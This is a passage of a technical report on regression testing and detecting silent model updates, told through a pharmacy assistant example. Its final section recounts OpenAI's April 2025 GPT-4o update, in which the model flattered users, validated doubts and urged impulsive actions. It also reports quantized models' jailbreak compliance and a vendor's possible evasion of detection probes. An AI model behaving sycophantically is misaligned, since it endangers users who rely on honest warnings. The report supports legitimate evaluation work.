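| Llama 3.1 8B | KV-FP8 | 1,241 | 1,042 | 0.79 | 0.00002 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | KV-FP8 | 453 | 395 | 0.29 | 0.025 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | w8a8 | 485 | 362 | 0.61 | 0.00001 |

The unchanged model's answers flipped between right and wrong on 331 questions, almost equally in both directions. The FP8 version's answers flipped on 2,201 questions with no sign of a loss in accuracy, so a large number of flips is evidence of a regression only if most of them are new failures.

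The smallest loss the paper presents as detected is the 0.29 points in the fifth row, rounded to 0.3%. The evidence for this loss is fairly weak. Accepting an alarm from any of three tests can triple the risk of a false alarm, from 5% to 15%. Dividing the 0.05 threshold by three to compensate gives 0.017, and none of the three p-values for this model is that low. The losses of 0.61 and 0.79 points easily meet the stricter threshold.

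The w8a16 row is more relevant to the pharmacy, which has to watch for losses in a single subject. The pooled test found nothing, but the max drop test gave a p-value of 0.014, mainly because a set of graduate-level science questions had 17 new failures and only 4 repairs. This result could still be due to chance, since the paper compares 17 model variants with their baselines.

Kübler and colleagues also suggest shrinking suites by removing cases that never flip. In ten runs at a low temperature, 5,604 of 12,032 exam questions always gave the same result. The remaining questions included 86% of the flips that heavy compression caused. Removing stable cases is reasonable when testing compression, which changes a model only slightly, but riskier when a vendor replaces the model. Stable cases can regress too, as they did in the toxicity tests by Ma and colleagues, so the pharmacy should keep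 its warfarin cases even if their results look stable.

### Harms too rare to appear in a test

The paired test needs failures to count, and the worst ones may never appear in a suite. Suppose the assistant answers 1,000 independent test questions about medicines without a dangerous mistake. If its true rate of dangerous answers is *p*, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

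(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

A rate of 0.3% is therefore still possible. At that rate, if customers ask 10,000 such questions a month, about 30 will get dangerous answers. An assistant that fails on average once in 1,000 questions would pass this test without a failure 37% of the time.

To rule out a failure rate ε, the team needs enough trials *n* to make (1 − ε)ⁿ no larger than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

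n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ε)

*Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses the same formula to decide when a rate is low enough to treat as zero in practice.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

If a system passes every trial, the number of trials needed to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below a given limit is roughly three divided by that limit. For a limit of one in 1,000, that means 2,995 trials, and a single failure raises the requirement to about 4,740. The trials also have to be independent and resemble what customers ask. A thousand rewordings of one question about warfarin would reveal very little about how the system answers questions about paracetamol.

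*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares a clean test with a single observed harm as evidence of whether a safety measure has halved the rate of harm or changed nothing. In its example of a 520-trial test, if the original rate is one in 10,000, a clean result raises the odds of an improvement by only about 3%. One harmful output nearly doubles the odds that nothing has improved. The pharmacy therefore learns more about very rare harms from investigating one bad answer than from another clean run of a few hundred questions.

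### Testing after every update

With a threshold of 0.05, up to one in twenty comparisons where nothing got worse can raise a false alarm. The pharmacy makes 435 updates a year, so testing each one at that threshold could produce about 22 false alarms even if every update were harmless. Staff who investigate that many harmless updates may start to ignore the alarms.

One remedy is an error budget, a limit on the chance of any false alarm over a whole period. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest way to divide this budget, splits it equally among the tests. A yearly budget of 5% spread over 435 updates gives each a threshold of about 0.0001. The stricter threshold makes the test less sensitive. With no repairs, five new failures are enough for an alarm at 0.05, but the stricter threshold requires 14. The update that raised failures from 20 to 30 would not trigger an alarm.

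The pharmacy could also split the five percentage points unequally, reserving four for the two base model updates and spreading the last over the other 433 updates. Each base model update would then have a threshold of 0.02, so the same result, with its p-value of 0.015, would raise an alarm if it followed one of them. The team has to fix the split before it sees any results. It can also rerun both versions after an alarm and act only if the loss appears again. For harmless updates, requiring two independent results below 0.05 cuts the expected false alarms from about 22 a year to about one.

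A related problem is that when a team retests a stream of results after each new one, every test is another chance of a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a common version of this practice, rerunning a standard significance test on the latest results whenever a new one arrived. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed.

Sequential methods based on e-values let a team check results repeatedly as they arrive while still limiting the risk of a false alarm. An e-value is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 when nothing has become worse. A series of e-values works like a bet in which the team starts with one unit of imaginary money. Before seeing each case whose result changed, the team stakes half its money on a new failure. A new failure multiplies the money by 1.5, and a repair multiplies it by 0.5. If both are equally likely,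 the bet is fair and the money does not grow on average. Ville's inequality, a 1939 result, then limits the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α to α. For a 5% risk of a false alarm, the team therefore sounds the alarm when the money reaches 20. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models, uses the same 1/α threshold to decide when to reject a hypothesis.

With 14 new failures and 4 repairs, the money ends at

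1.5¹⁴ × 0.5⁴ ≈ 18.2

This is just short of 20, although the same result was significant under the McNemar test. The standard is stricter because it lets the pharmacy check the result at any time, so the pharmacy can add more cases and continue the bet. One more new failure would take the money to 27, and the 5% limit would still hold, whereas adding cases to an ordinary test because its first result was borderline would break its guarantee. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses the same property to let auditors choose their next test cases based on earlier answers.

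E-values limit false alarms when one question is tested repeatedly, but the allowed error rate still has to be divided among separate questions. Li's monitor runs a separate bet for every combination of topic and quality criterion and applies a Bonferroni correction across them. In a simulation where quality fell slightly in only one topic, separate monitors detected the drop, but a single monitor for all topics never did.

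Li also addresses the possibility that the judge model, rather than the system, has changed. The judge regularly rescores a fixed set of old answers that people have already labeled. Because those answers never change, a shift in their scores can come only from the judge. When Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system. Stricter instructions for the judge were harder to diagnose, and the method identified them as the cause in 110 of 120 runs.

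### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "safe"

A test may find no loss because there is none or because the suite is too small. Suppose the pharmacy has only 100 cases about medicines, and an update causes three new failures and one repair. The p-value is 0.31, far from significant. But the failure rate in the sample rose by 2 percentage points, and a rough 95% upper limit for the true rise is 5 points. A team that takes this result as proof of safety would approve an update that may have made one more answer in twenty dangerous. Kübler and colleagues also warn that a model that barely passes their test may still be slightly worse.

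A better approach is to set a tolerance in advance, the largest loss the team would accept, and require evidence that the true loss is smaller. The team assumes the update is unacceptably worse unless the upper limit for the loss is below the tolerance. With a tolerance of 1 point, the update does not pass on the 100-case result or on the earlier 1,000-case result, whose upper limit is about 1.7 points.

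Passing such a test takes more data. If 1.8% of cases flip, as in the 1,000-case example, and the update is harmless, the pharmacy needs about 4,500 cases for an 80% chance of showing that the failure rate rose by less than half a percentage point. A small suite therefore delays an update under this test, although it would make approval easier under the ordinary one.

Evaluations of language models already use tolerances, though not always with this burden of proof. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, uses a margin of 5% of the scoring scale to judge whether results at temperature zero and at the default temperature are equivalent. Li's monitor also has a 5% margin, but that margin makes alarms rarer, because evidence of a loss builds up only when quality falls by more than 5%. The absence of an alarm from such a monitor does not show that the loss is below 5%.

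The right tolerance depends on the harm. A 5% margin may be acceptable for the tone of a reply, but the pharmacy would not accept 5% more customers on warfarin getting approval for ibuprofen. The choice of baseline also matters. If each of the 26 prompt updates in a year makes the assistant 0.1 points worse, each could pass a 0.5-point tolerance while the total loss reaches 2.6 points. Comparing each new version with a fixed, approved baseline as well as with its predecessor prevents small losses from adding up unnoticed.

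## Detecting a vendor's unannounced changes from outside

A team normally runs its regression suite when someone announces an update. If the pharmacy's vendor makes a silent update, changing the hosted model without notice, nobody knows there is anything to test. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, checked what nine model vendors disclose. Eight published a changelog, but only two flagged changes that matter for safety. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model served under a given name was the one described in the vendor's safety report.

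OpenAI's older interface returns a code, called a system fingerprint, meant to identify the configuration that produced a reply. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these codes between March and May 2026, using one fixed prompt and six model names. The pinned name gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 returned 163 different codes, and the name with the fewest returned 37, so investigating every new code would be impractical. OpenAI now lists the field as deprecated and has left it out of its newer interface.

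Ristea and Mavroudis describe how special hardware could instead sign each reply together with a record of the model and settings that produced it. This needs the vendor's cooperation and a signing infrastructure that AI services do not yet have, so for now the pharmacy has to work out from the replies whether the model has changed.

### One endpoint at two times

Comparing one old reply with one new reply does not help, because an unchanged model also varies. The pharmacy has to compare distributions, meaning how often the endpoint gives each possible reply. Let P(y | x) be the probability of reply *y* to prompt *x* last week, and Q(y | x) the same probability today. The hypothesis to test is that

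P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt *x* in the test

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an early test of this kind for language models. It collects several replies to each prompt from both sources and scores each pair of replies by the number of positions at which they have the same token. If *y* and *y′* are old replies, *z* and *z′* are new ones, and *k* is the score, the distance between the two distributions is

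E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

where E means the average over pairs. If nothing has changed, old and new replies resemble each other as much as replies from the same source do, and the distance is close to zero.

The test detected compressed or watermarked models with a median success rate of 77.4%, using 25 prompts and ten replies to each. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints that served four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave a different distribution of replies from the model files Meta had released. The pharmacy has no such files for a closed model, so it would have to compare the endpoint's replies with its earlier ones.

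### Log-probability tracking

Each of those audits cost less than a dollar, but hourly checks on many endpoints would still be expensive. One attempt to monitor five models with ordinary benchmarks, DailyBench, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, cut the cost by requesting a single token. Some endpoints also return the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave them. These numbers contain much more information than the token itself. The method works as follows:

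1. Send the one-letter prompt "x" and request one token of output, with the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens.
2. Repeat the request to collect *N* samples from an earlier period and *N* from a later one.
3. Average each token's log-probability within each period. If a token is missing from one reply's list, use the lowest value in that list, since the true value cannot be higher.
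4. Calculate the average difference S = (1/m) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|, where *m* is the number of tokens and aᵢ and bᵢ are token *i*'s earlier and later averages.
5. Mix all 2*N* samples, split them at random into two groups of *N*, and recalculate S. After many such splits, the p-value is the share in which S is at least as large as the real one.

Suppose three tokens average −0.70, −1.40 and −2.30 last week and −0.80, −1.20 and −2.36 this week. The absolute differences are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.06, so their mean, S, is 0.12. Whether that is large depends on how much the values normally fluctuate, which the random splits measure.

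A one-letter prompt is enough to detect a change because fine-tuning and compression usually alter weights throughout a model, which affects its answers even to unrelated prompts. A 33-token prompt improved detection by only about one percentage point.

To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered copies of a model. Some copies have had a little extra training, and others have had weights removed or random noise added, in amounts from tiny to severe. Accuracy here is the chance that a method gives a higher score when comparing the original with an altered copy than when comparing the original with itself. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect method would score 1. The table gives results for 290 copies of five open models. The costs assume hourly sampling at GPT-4.1's prices.

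| Method | Accuracy | Cost per year | Smallest share of removed weights it reliably detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 | 1/16 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 | 1/2 |
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 | 1/1,024 or less |

The confidence intervals overlap, so the overall advantage over the algebra questions could be due to chance. The costs differ by a factor of more than 2,000. None of the methods was good at detecting small updates made with LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that changes the model much less than ordinary fine-tuning.

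The method's main limitation is that many endpoints do not return log-probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many vendors' models, returned them. In September 2025, OpenAI also began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which would raise the yearly cost from 14 cents to about $1.70.

### How often endpoints change

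Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, hourly tests would have produced about 438 false alarms per endpoint a year. They therefore compared each 24-sample window with the next and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. The table gives the figures for seven of the providers.

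| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Combined years of observation | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| All ten | 37 | 189 | 42.8 | 0.86 |

At the average rate, an endpoint has about a 58% chance of at least one such change in a year, but the risk depends heavily on the provider. At that rate, OpenAI's endpoints would probably have triggered about six alarms, but they triggered none. Almost all the suspected changes (34 of 37) affected open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The company that hosts such a model chooses how to compress and run it, so the endpoint may be less stable than customers expect.

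Log-probability tracking found no change in OpenAI's pinned model gpt-4o-2024-08-06 between June and December 2025. In spring 2026, requests to the same model name returned 129 different system fingerprints. Although the two periods don't overlap, the changing fingerprints probably reflect changes in OpenAI's servers that have little effect on the model's output.

Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers about the earlier alarms in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. No provider confirmed or denied a specific change, so the figure of 37 depends on the threshold, and a looser threshold would have produced more alarms.

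### Inputs with two nearly tied answers

Most endpoints return only text. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) developed a method for them, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens are tied, or nearly tied, as the most probable next token.

To see why such prompts are useful, suppose only two tokens have a real chance. The model gives them raw scores z₁ and z₂, and at temperature T the probability of the first is

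p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z₁ − z₂)/T))

Now suppose a small update raises z₁ by 0.01. The table shows how p₁ changes for a tied pair and for a pair in which the first token already leads by 2.

| Lead of the first token | p₁ at T = 1 | p₁ at T = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 → 0.01 | 50.0% → 50.2% | 50.0% → over 99.9% |
| 2 → 2.01 | 88.1% → 88.2% | 100% → 100% |

At a temperature of 1, detecting either change would take a huge number of samples. At a very low temperature, the tied prompt goes from giving two answers equally often to giving only one, while the other prompt's output doesn't change. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit for a tied prompt and falls to zero for a prompt with a single leading token.

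Exact ties between tokens would almost never happen if computers didn't round numbers. When a tie occurs, small fluctuations on the server determine which token the model outputs. B3IT finds border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer. If two tied tokens are equally likely to be output, three tries have a 75% chance of producing both.

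The method then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a reference and later requests three new answers to each. It compares the old and new answers using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their proportions. If a prompt used to give two answers equally often and now gives only one of them, the distance is 0.5. Even if nothing had changed, three samples from that prompt would give an average distance of 0.25 by chance, so the method averages over several prompts.

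On an extended TinyChange benchmark with nine models, B3IT reached an accuracy of 0.9 for about $2.20 a year, while Model Equality Testing, adapted to temperature zero, reached 0.88 for $67. Chauvin and colleagues then searched 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers, and found border inputs on 78% of the endpoints. The search failed on two endpoints because they hid the model's reasoning, which included the first token.

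They had already monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier list daily for 23 days, and eight showed a lasting change. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study. The two rates are hard to compare because the second study favored cheap endpoints, lasted only three weeks and used a different rule for detecting changes.

The public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, explains one of the eight changes. The company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion, so B3IT had detected a real replacement, but not a secret one. Vendors may also have announced some of the other changes in these studies in places where customers did not look.

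B3IT depends on a very low temperature, so it cannot run as designed on Anthropic's newest interface, which no longer lets customers set one.

### Fixed prompts and newer tests

Border inputs belong to one model, so a team may have to find new ones after every change. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, a paper from March 2026, use the same prompts for every endpoint. Their system, Stability Monitor, sends 800 short requests every few hours and converts the replies into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. For each prompt it calculates the energy distance

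2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

where X and X′ are vectors from the baseline, Y and Y′ are new ones, and ‖X − Y‖ is the distance between two of them. It adds the results over all prompts and obtains a p-value from random splits, as in log-probability tracking. It then uses e-values to combine the evidence from successive checks. After an alarm, the newest set of replies becomes the baseline.

Leshin and colleagues tested the system on a local server by changing one thing at a time. It detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and 8-bit compression at the next hourly check. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Because the prompts are fixed, the system can also compare companies that host the same model. In November 2025, Moonshot's own endpoint for its Kimi K2 model showed no changes, while DeepInfra's endpoint for the same model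 set off an alarm at nearly every check. Alarms on such an endpoint are of little use for detecting updates, because its normal instability also sets them off.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with even simpler prompts. The test asks a model to choose an item from each of five short lists, such as numbers or colors, 50 times per list. Models differ in how often they choose each item, so the frequencies form a fingerprint. The researchers designed the test to catch resellers that substitute a cheaper model, and it separated all 240 ordered pairs of 16 recent models. Each check took 250 requests and cost $0.003 to $0.048 for the four models they priced. Comparing an endpoint with its own past results once a day would cost the pharmacy about $1 to $18 a year. The test works at ordinary temperatures, and the tested models included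 Claude Sonnet 5.5.

### From "changed" to "less safe"

An alarm from any of these methods is evidence that the distribution of the endpoint's replies has changed, but it does not identify the cause, and many causes are harmless. When Stability Monitor flagged an endpoint run by the hosting company Parasail in December 2025, Parasail confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. One of the alarms in the log-probability study probably came from a superficial change in how the endpoint converted tokens to text, since the probabilities stayed the same. Miao and colleagues' test often raised an alarm when they kept the same model and made only a minor change to its settings, such as adding a neutral system prompt.

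Even a change to the model itself may not affect safety. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three small chat models with 8-bit and 4-bit compressed copies. In one test, Kaya gave the models harmful requests and supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer. The 8-bit copies reproduced the original's text exactly for only 7% to 35% of the requests. A judge model's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of the answers, but about equally in both directions, so the rate of harmful answers did not change significantly. A sensitive detector could well flag such a copy, as Stability Monitor did for an 8-bit copy of a larger model.

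The standard 4-bit copies gave mixed results. The first row of the table is from the test with a supplied opening, and the second is from 400 jailbreak prompts that the model answered from the start.

| Change in percentage points | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, opening supplied | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Compliance with jailbreaks | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

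Only the 6.2-point increase and the 10.3-point drop were statistically significant. The same kind of compression made one model less safe in one test and another more cautious in a different test. The more cautious model also refused more harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks, so its change was not a clear improvement.

The size of a change does not predict its effect on safety. When Kaya applied half of the 4-bit rounding error to the Llama model, a standard measure of text prediction hardly changed, but the model's rate of compliance with jailbreaks fell by 5.8 points. Another compression format disturbed Qwen2.5-3B's text prediction more than any other usable format, but did not significantly change its rate of harmful answers in the first test. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) reports that instruction-following, refusal and compliance with deceptive prompts deteriorate independently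 under compression. A team therefore cannot use the strength of an alarm to decide whether to run a safety test.

### Changes that a detector can miss

A detector can catch only changes that affect the prompts it sends. Suppose the pharmacy's vendor adds a filter that sends messages about overdoses to a different model. The answer to the letter "x" stays the same, so log-probability tracking raises no alarm. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used Model Equality Testing on unofficial resellers, cautions that a pass shows equality only on the samples tested. The test by Miao and colleagues also missed some changes that the researchers had classed as large. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek Flash each passed all 100 checks under some of those settings.

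A change can also affect only some of the traffic. If a vendor sends a random 5% of requests to a new model, a B3IT check with 15 requests has a 46% chance of never reaching it. If the vendor then moves the remaining traffic over gradually, a method that compares each day with the next may find only small differences each time. Stability Monitor suits this case better because it keeps the same baseline until it raises an alarm.

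A dishonest vendor could recognize the test prompts and send them to the old model. An hourly request containing only the letter "x" is easy to spot. *KBF* (2026), another method for checking whether resellers serve the right model, raises this objection to fixed sets of questions. Chauvin and colleagues reply that this deception could create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being caught would damage the vendor's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

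Monitoring real traffic covers some of these gaps. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) tested this approach on an AI scribe, software that drafts doctors' notes. After a known model update in a rheumatology department, the drafts became more concise, and doctors had to restructure them or remove unnecessary text less often. The monitors detected the shift from the drafts and edits. But real traffic also changes when users behave differently, for instance if doctors start to trust the drafts and check them less carefully.

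### Using a cheap alarm to start an expensive test

These detectors are useful because they cost much less than a safety test. Suppose one run of the pharmacy's regression suite costs $40, including grading. Hourly runs would cost about $350,000 a year. Monthly runs would cost $480, but a silent update would go untested for about two weeks on average. Adding an hourly detector for a few dollars would often shorten that delay to about a day, and running the suite three extra times a year in response to alarms would cost $120.

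After an alarm, the pharmacy should first repeat the check, since a temporary server problem may have caused the alarm. If the difference remains, the pharmacy should run the suite with its own prompt, index and tools unchanged and compare the results case by case with the last approved run. The old model may no longer be available, so this comparison is possible only if the pharmacy saved the replies from that run. It needs their full text, not just the scores, in case the grader has also changed.

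Chishti and Oyinloye (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose organizing such a suite by type of risk and blocking any update that fails a required standard. In exploratory tests on several model versions, they found that targeted tests could reveal losses that overall scores missed. But the pharmacy cannot block a silent update, which is already in use with customers by the time a test fails. The pharmacy can only send questions about medicines to a pharmacist until the suite passes.

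Abraham and Bucknall suggest a weaker response for vendors. A vendor would have to update its documentation after measurable drift, but would run a full new evaluation only after a large change in capability or refusals, or after a new dangerous capability appeared. That may be reasonable for a vendor that knows what it changed, but the pharmacy doesn't know, and it can't tell whether refusals have changed until it has run the suite.

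The pharmacy should continue the monthly runs even if the detector finds no change, because they include the questions about overdoses and drug combinations that the detector doesn't use. It should also add new cases to these runs. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on a fresh set of requests as well as the fixed one, since the requests a system receives can change too. If customers start asking about a newly approved blood thinner, the assistant may give dangerous answers even though no component has changed.

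## ChatGPT in April 2025: changes that passed alone and failed together

A vendor can test an update in ways its customers cannot, because it knows what it changed, can keep the old version for comparison, and can try the new one on a sample of real users. OpenAI did all of this in April 2025 and still released a version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that it withdrew within days. The model was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users and flattered them excessively. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the chatbot praised the potential of a cafe serving soggy cereal, which a user had proposed as a joke. Their New York Times investigation draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

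Sycophancy can also be dangerous. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Suppose a customer tells the pharmacy's assistant that she feels fine and has decided to stop taking warfarin. A sycophantic assistant might praise the decision when it should warn her that stopping could cause a blood clot and that she should speak to a pharmacist before she stops.

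| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | Completed the release |
| Sunday, April 27 | Concluded that the model's behavior was unacceptable and changed the system prompt late that night |
| Monday, April 28 | Began returning users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours |

Free users got the earlier version back before paying users did, according to The Decoder (2025). OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle. The Decoder noted at the release that the company mentioned changes to how the model saved memories and better skills in science and mathematics, but gave no detailed list. OpenAI also published no benchmark scores because it considered the improvements hard to quantify. The update was available only in ChatGPT, so products built on OpenAI's API did not receive it (Neowin, 2025).

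### The suspected cause

OpenAI tests many small training changes separately, combines them into one model and then evaluates that model. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes had each looked beneficial individually but may together have made the model sycophantic.

The suspected mechanism involves reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. In a simple version, if sᵢ(y) is the score that signal *i* gives to reply *y*, and wᵢ is the weight of that signal, the total reward is

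R(y) = w₁s₁(y) + w₂s₂(y) + … + wₙsₙ(y)

The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Ratings can favor agreeable replies, so the new signal probably increased the shift toward sycophancy.

OpenAI has not published how it weighted the signals, so this example uses invented numbers to show how two changes might pass separately and fail together. Suppose the existing signals score an honest reply 3 points above a flattering one, and each change moves the balance 2 points toward flattery. The honest reply still scores 1 point higher after either change alone, but 1 point lower after both.

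| Changes included in training | Lead of the honest reply |
|---|---|
| Neither | +3 |
| First only | +1 |
| Second only | +1 |
| Both | −1 |

Each change by itself would pass a test that records only which reply wins, even though it removes two-thirds of the safety margin. Measuring the winning reply's lead would reveal that loss.

This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI has not confirmed it with a controlled experiment. An ablation would test it by retraining the model without one change at a time and measuring sycophancy in each version. Three changes allow eight combinations, so testing for interactions can quickly require many training runs.

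There is also some evidence for a simpler explanation. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and did not mention a combination of changes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries likewise report that staff traced it to the weight given to conversations that users had liked. If the feedback signal alone was enough to cause the fault, the incident was not an interaction between changes. Each change "looked beneficial", but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, so any of them could have made the model more sycophantic without its tests showing it.

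### Why four checks did not stop the launch

| Check | What it measured | Why it did not stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Performance on fixed sets of prompts about mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results were generally good, but no release test tracked sycophancy |
| Expert testing | Employees' impressions after long conversations with the model | Some thought the model felt "slightly off", but managers gave more weight to the other results |
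| Safety evaluations | Mainly help given to malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Flattering an ordinary user need not break a rule about dangerous content |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences between replies, and usage patterns | The users who tried the update liked it |

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had not turned that requirement into a release test. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not added that work to the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had already developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

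Accounts of the expert testing differ. According to OpenAI, its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the update's sycophancy. In both accounts, staff had doubts, and OpenAI launched the update anyway because the measured results were good. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) considered it the company's biggest mistake.

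Testers' doubts about an update are a good reason to write a new test before launch. They are weak evidence, though, and a company that blocked every update a tester disliked would release very little. In a passage Willison quoted in May 2026, Anthropic describes a classifier that checks whether its model pushes back, keeps its position when challenged and gives praise in proportion to merit. The pharmacy could write test cases on the same criteria, such as one in which a customer insists on a wrong dose after the assistant has corrected him.

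Even a small set of cases can reveal a large change. Suppose the pharmacy writes 60 cases, and the new version fails nine that the old one passed and fixes one that it failed. The one-sided McNemar test gives a p-value of about 0.011, which would justify delaying the update and writing more cases.

### When users approve of the fault

An A/B test gives different versions to different groups of users and compares the results. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in OpenAI's test preferred the April version's replies and were more likely to return to it daily. But training had already rewarded replies that users liked. If users like flattery, the same bias affects both the training and the test, so the test favors a version that flatters too much. Adding more users to the test would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

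Users also give ratings before most of the consequences appear. The customer who wants to stop taking warfarin may give a thumbs-up to an assistant that agrees with her. If she has a clot three weeks later, the positive rating remains in the data. Ratings are still useful for finding other faults, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they cannot replace a judgment about whether the advice was safe.

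Averages make rare harms difficult to see. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, an A/B test with 10,000 users would include about seven such people. Even if the new version harmed all seven, the average rating would barely change.

The number of returning users is similarly ambiguous. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said that the company did not measure success by time spent, but did watch whether users returned because this showed that ChatGPT was useful. People may also return for the flattery. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the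 year.

Complaints exposed the fault in April, but they are not a reliable safeguard either. Goedecke argues that the developers who complained on Twitter were not typical users, and that many others may have enjoyed the validation. On this view, the update drew criticism because its flattery was too obvious, and a subtler version might have gone unnoticed. When OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, users protested, partly because they found its successor cold. Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 people, or 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, still used GPT-4o every day. Because these users had chosen to stay with the old model, their preference is weak evidence of what most users want.

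A/B tests can still help if someone also grades the replies for sycophancy. The pharmacy could randomly sample replies from each group and ask pharmacists to mark every one that endorsed an unsafe decision. It would then approve the update only if ratings were acceptable and unsafe endorsements had not risen by more than a limit set in advance.

### Repairing the model with a prompt

A full rollback took about a day, but OpenAI could change the system prompt within hours. Willison (2025) published a comparison of the old and new prompts, which a user had extracted from ChatGPT. The old prompt included the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe", and the new one included the instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

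An OpenAI employee first blamed the original prompt for the problem. OpenAI later confirmed that the instruction to match the user's vibe was not the cause, and other observers reported that this instruction had been in the prompt for much longer. The new prompt was a temporary workaround for a fault in the model. If changing one component improves a system, that does not prove the component caused the problem.

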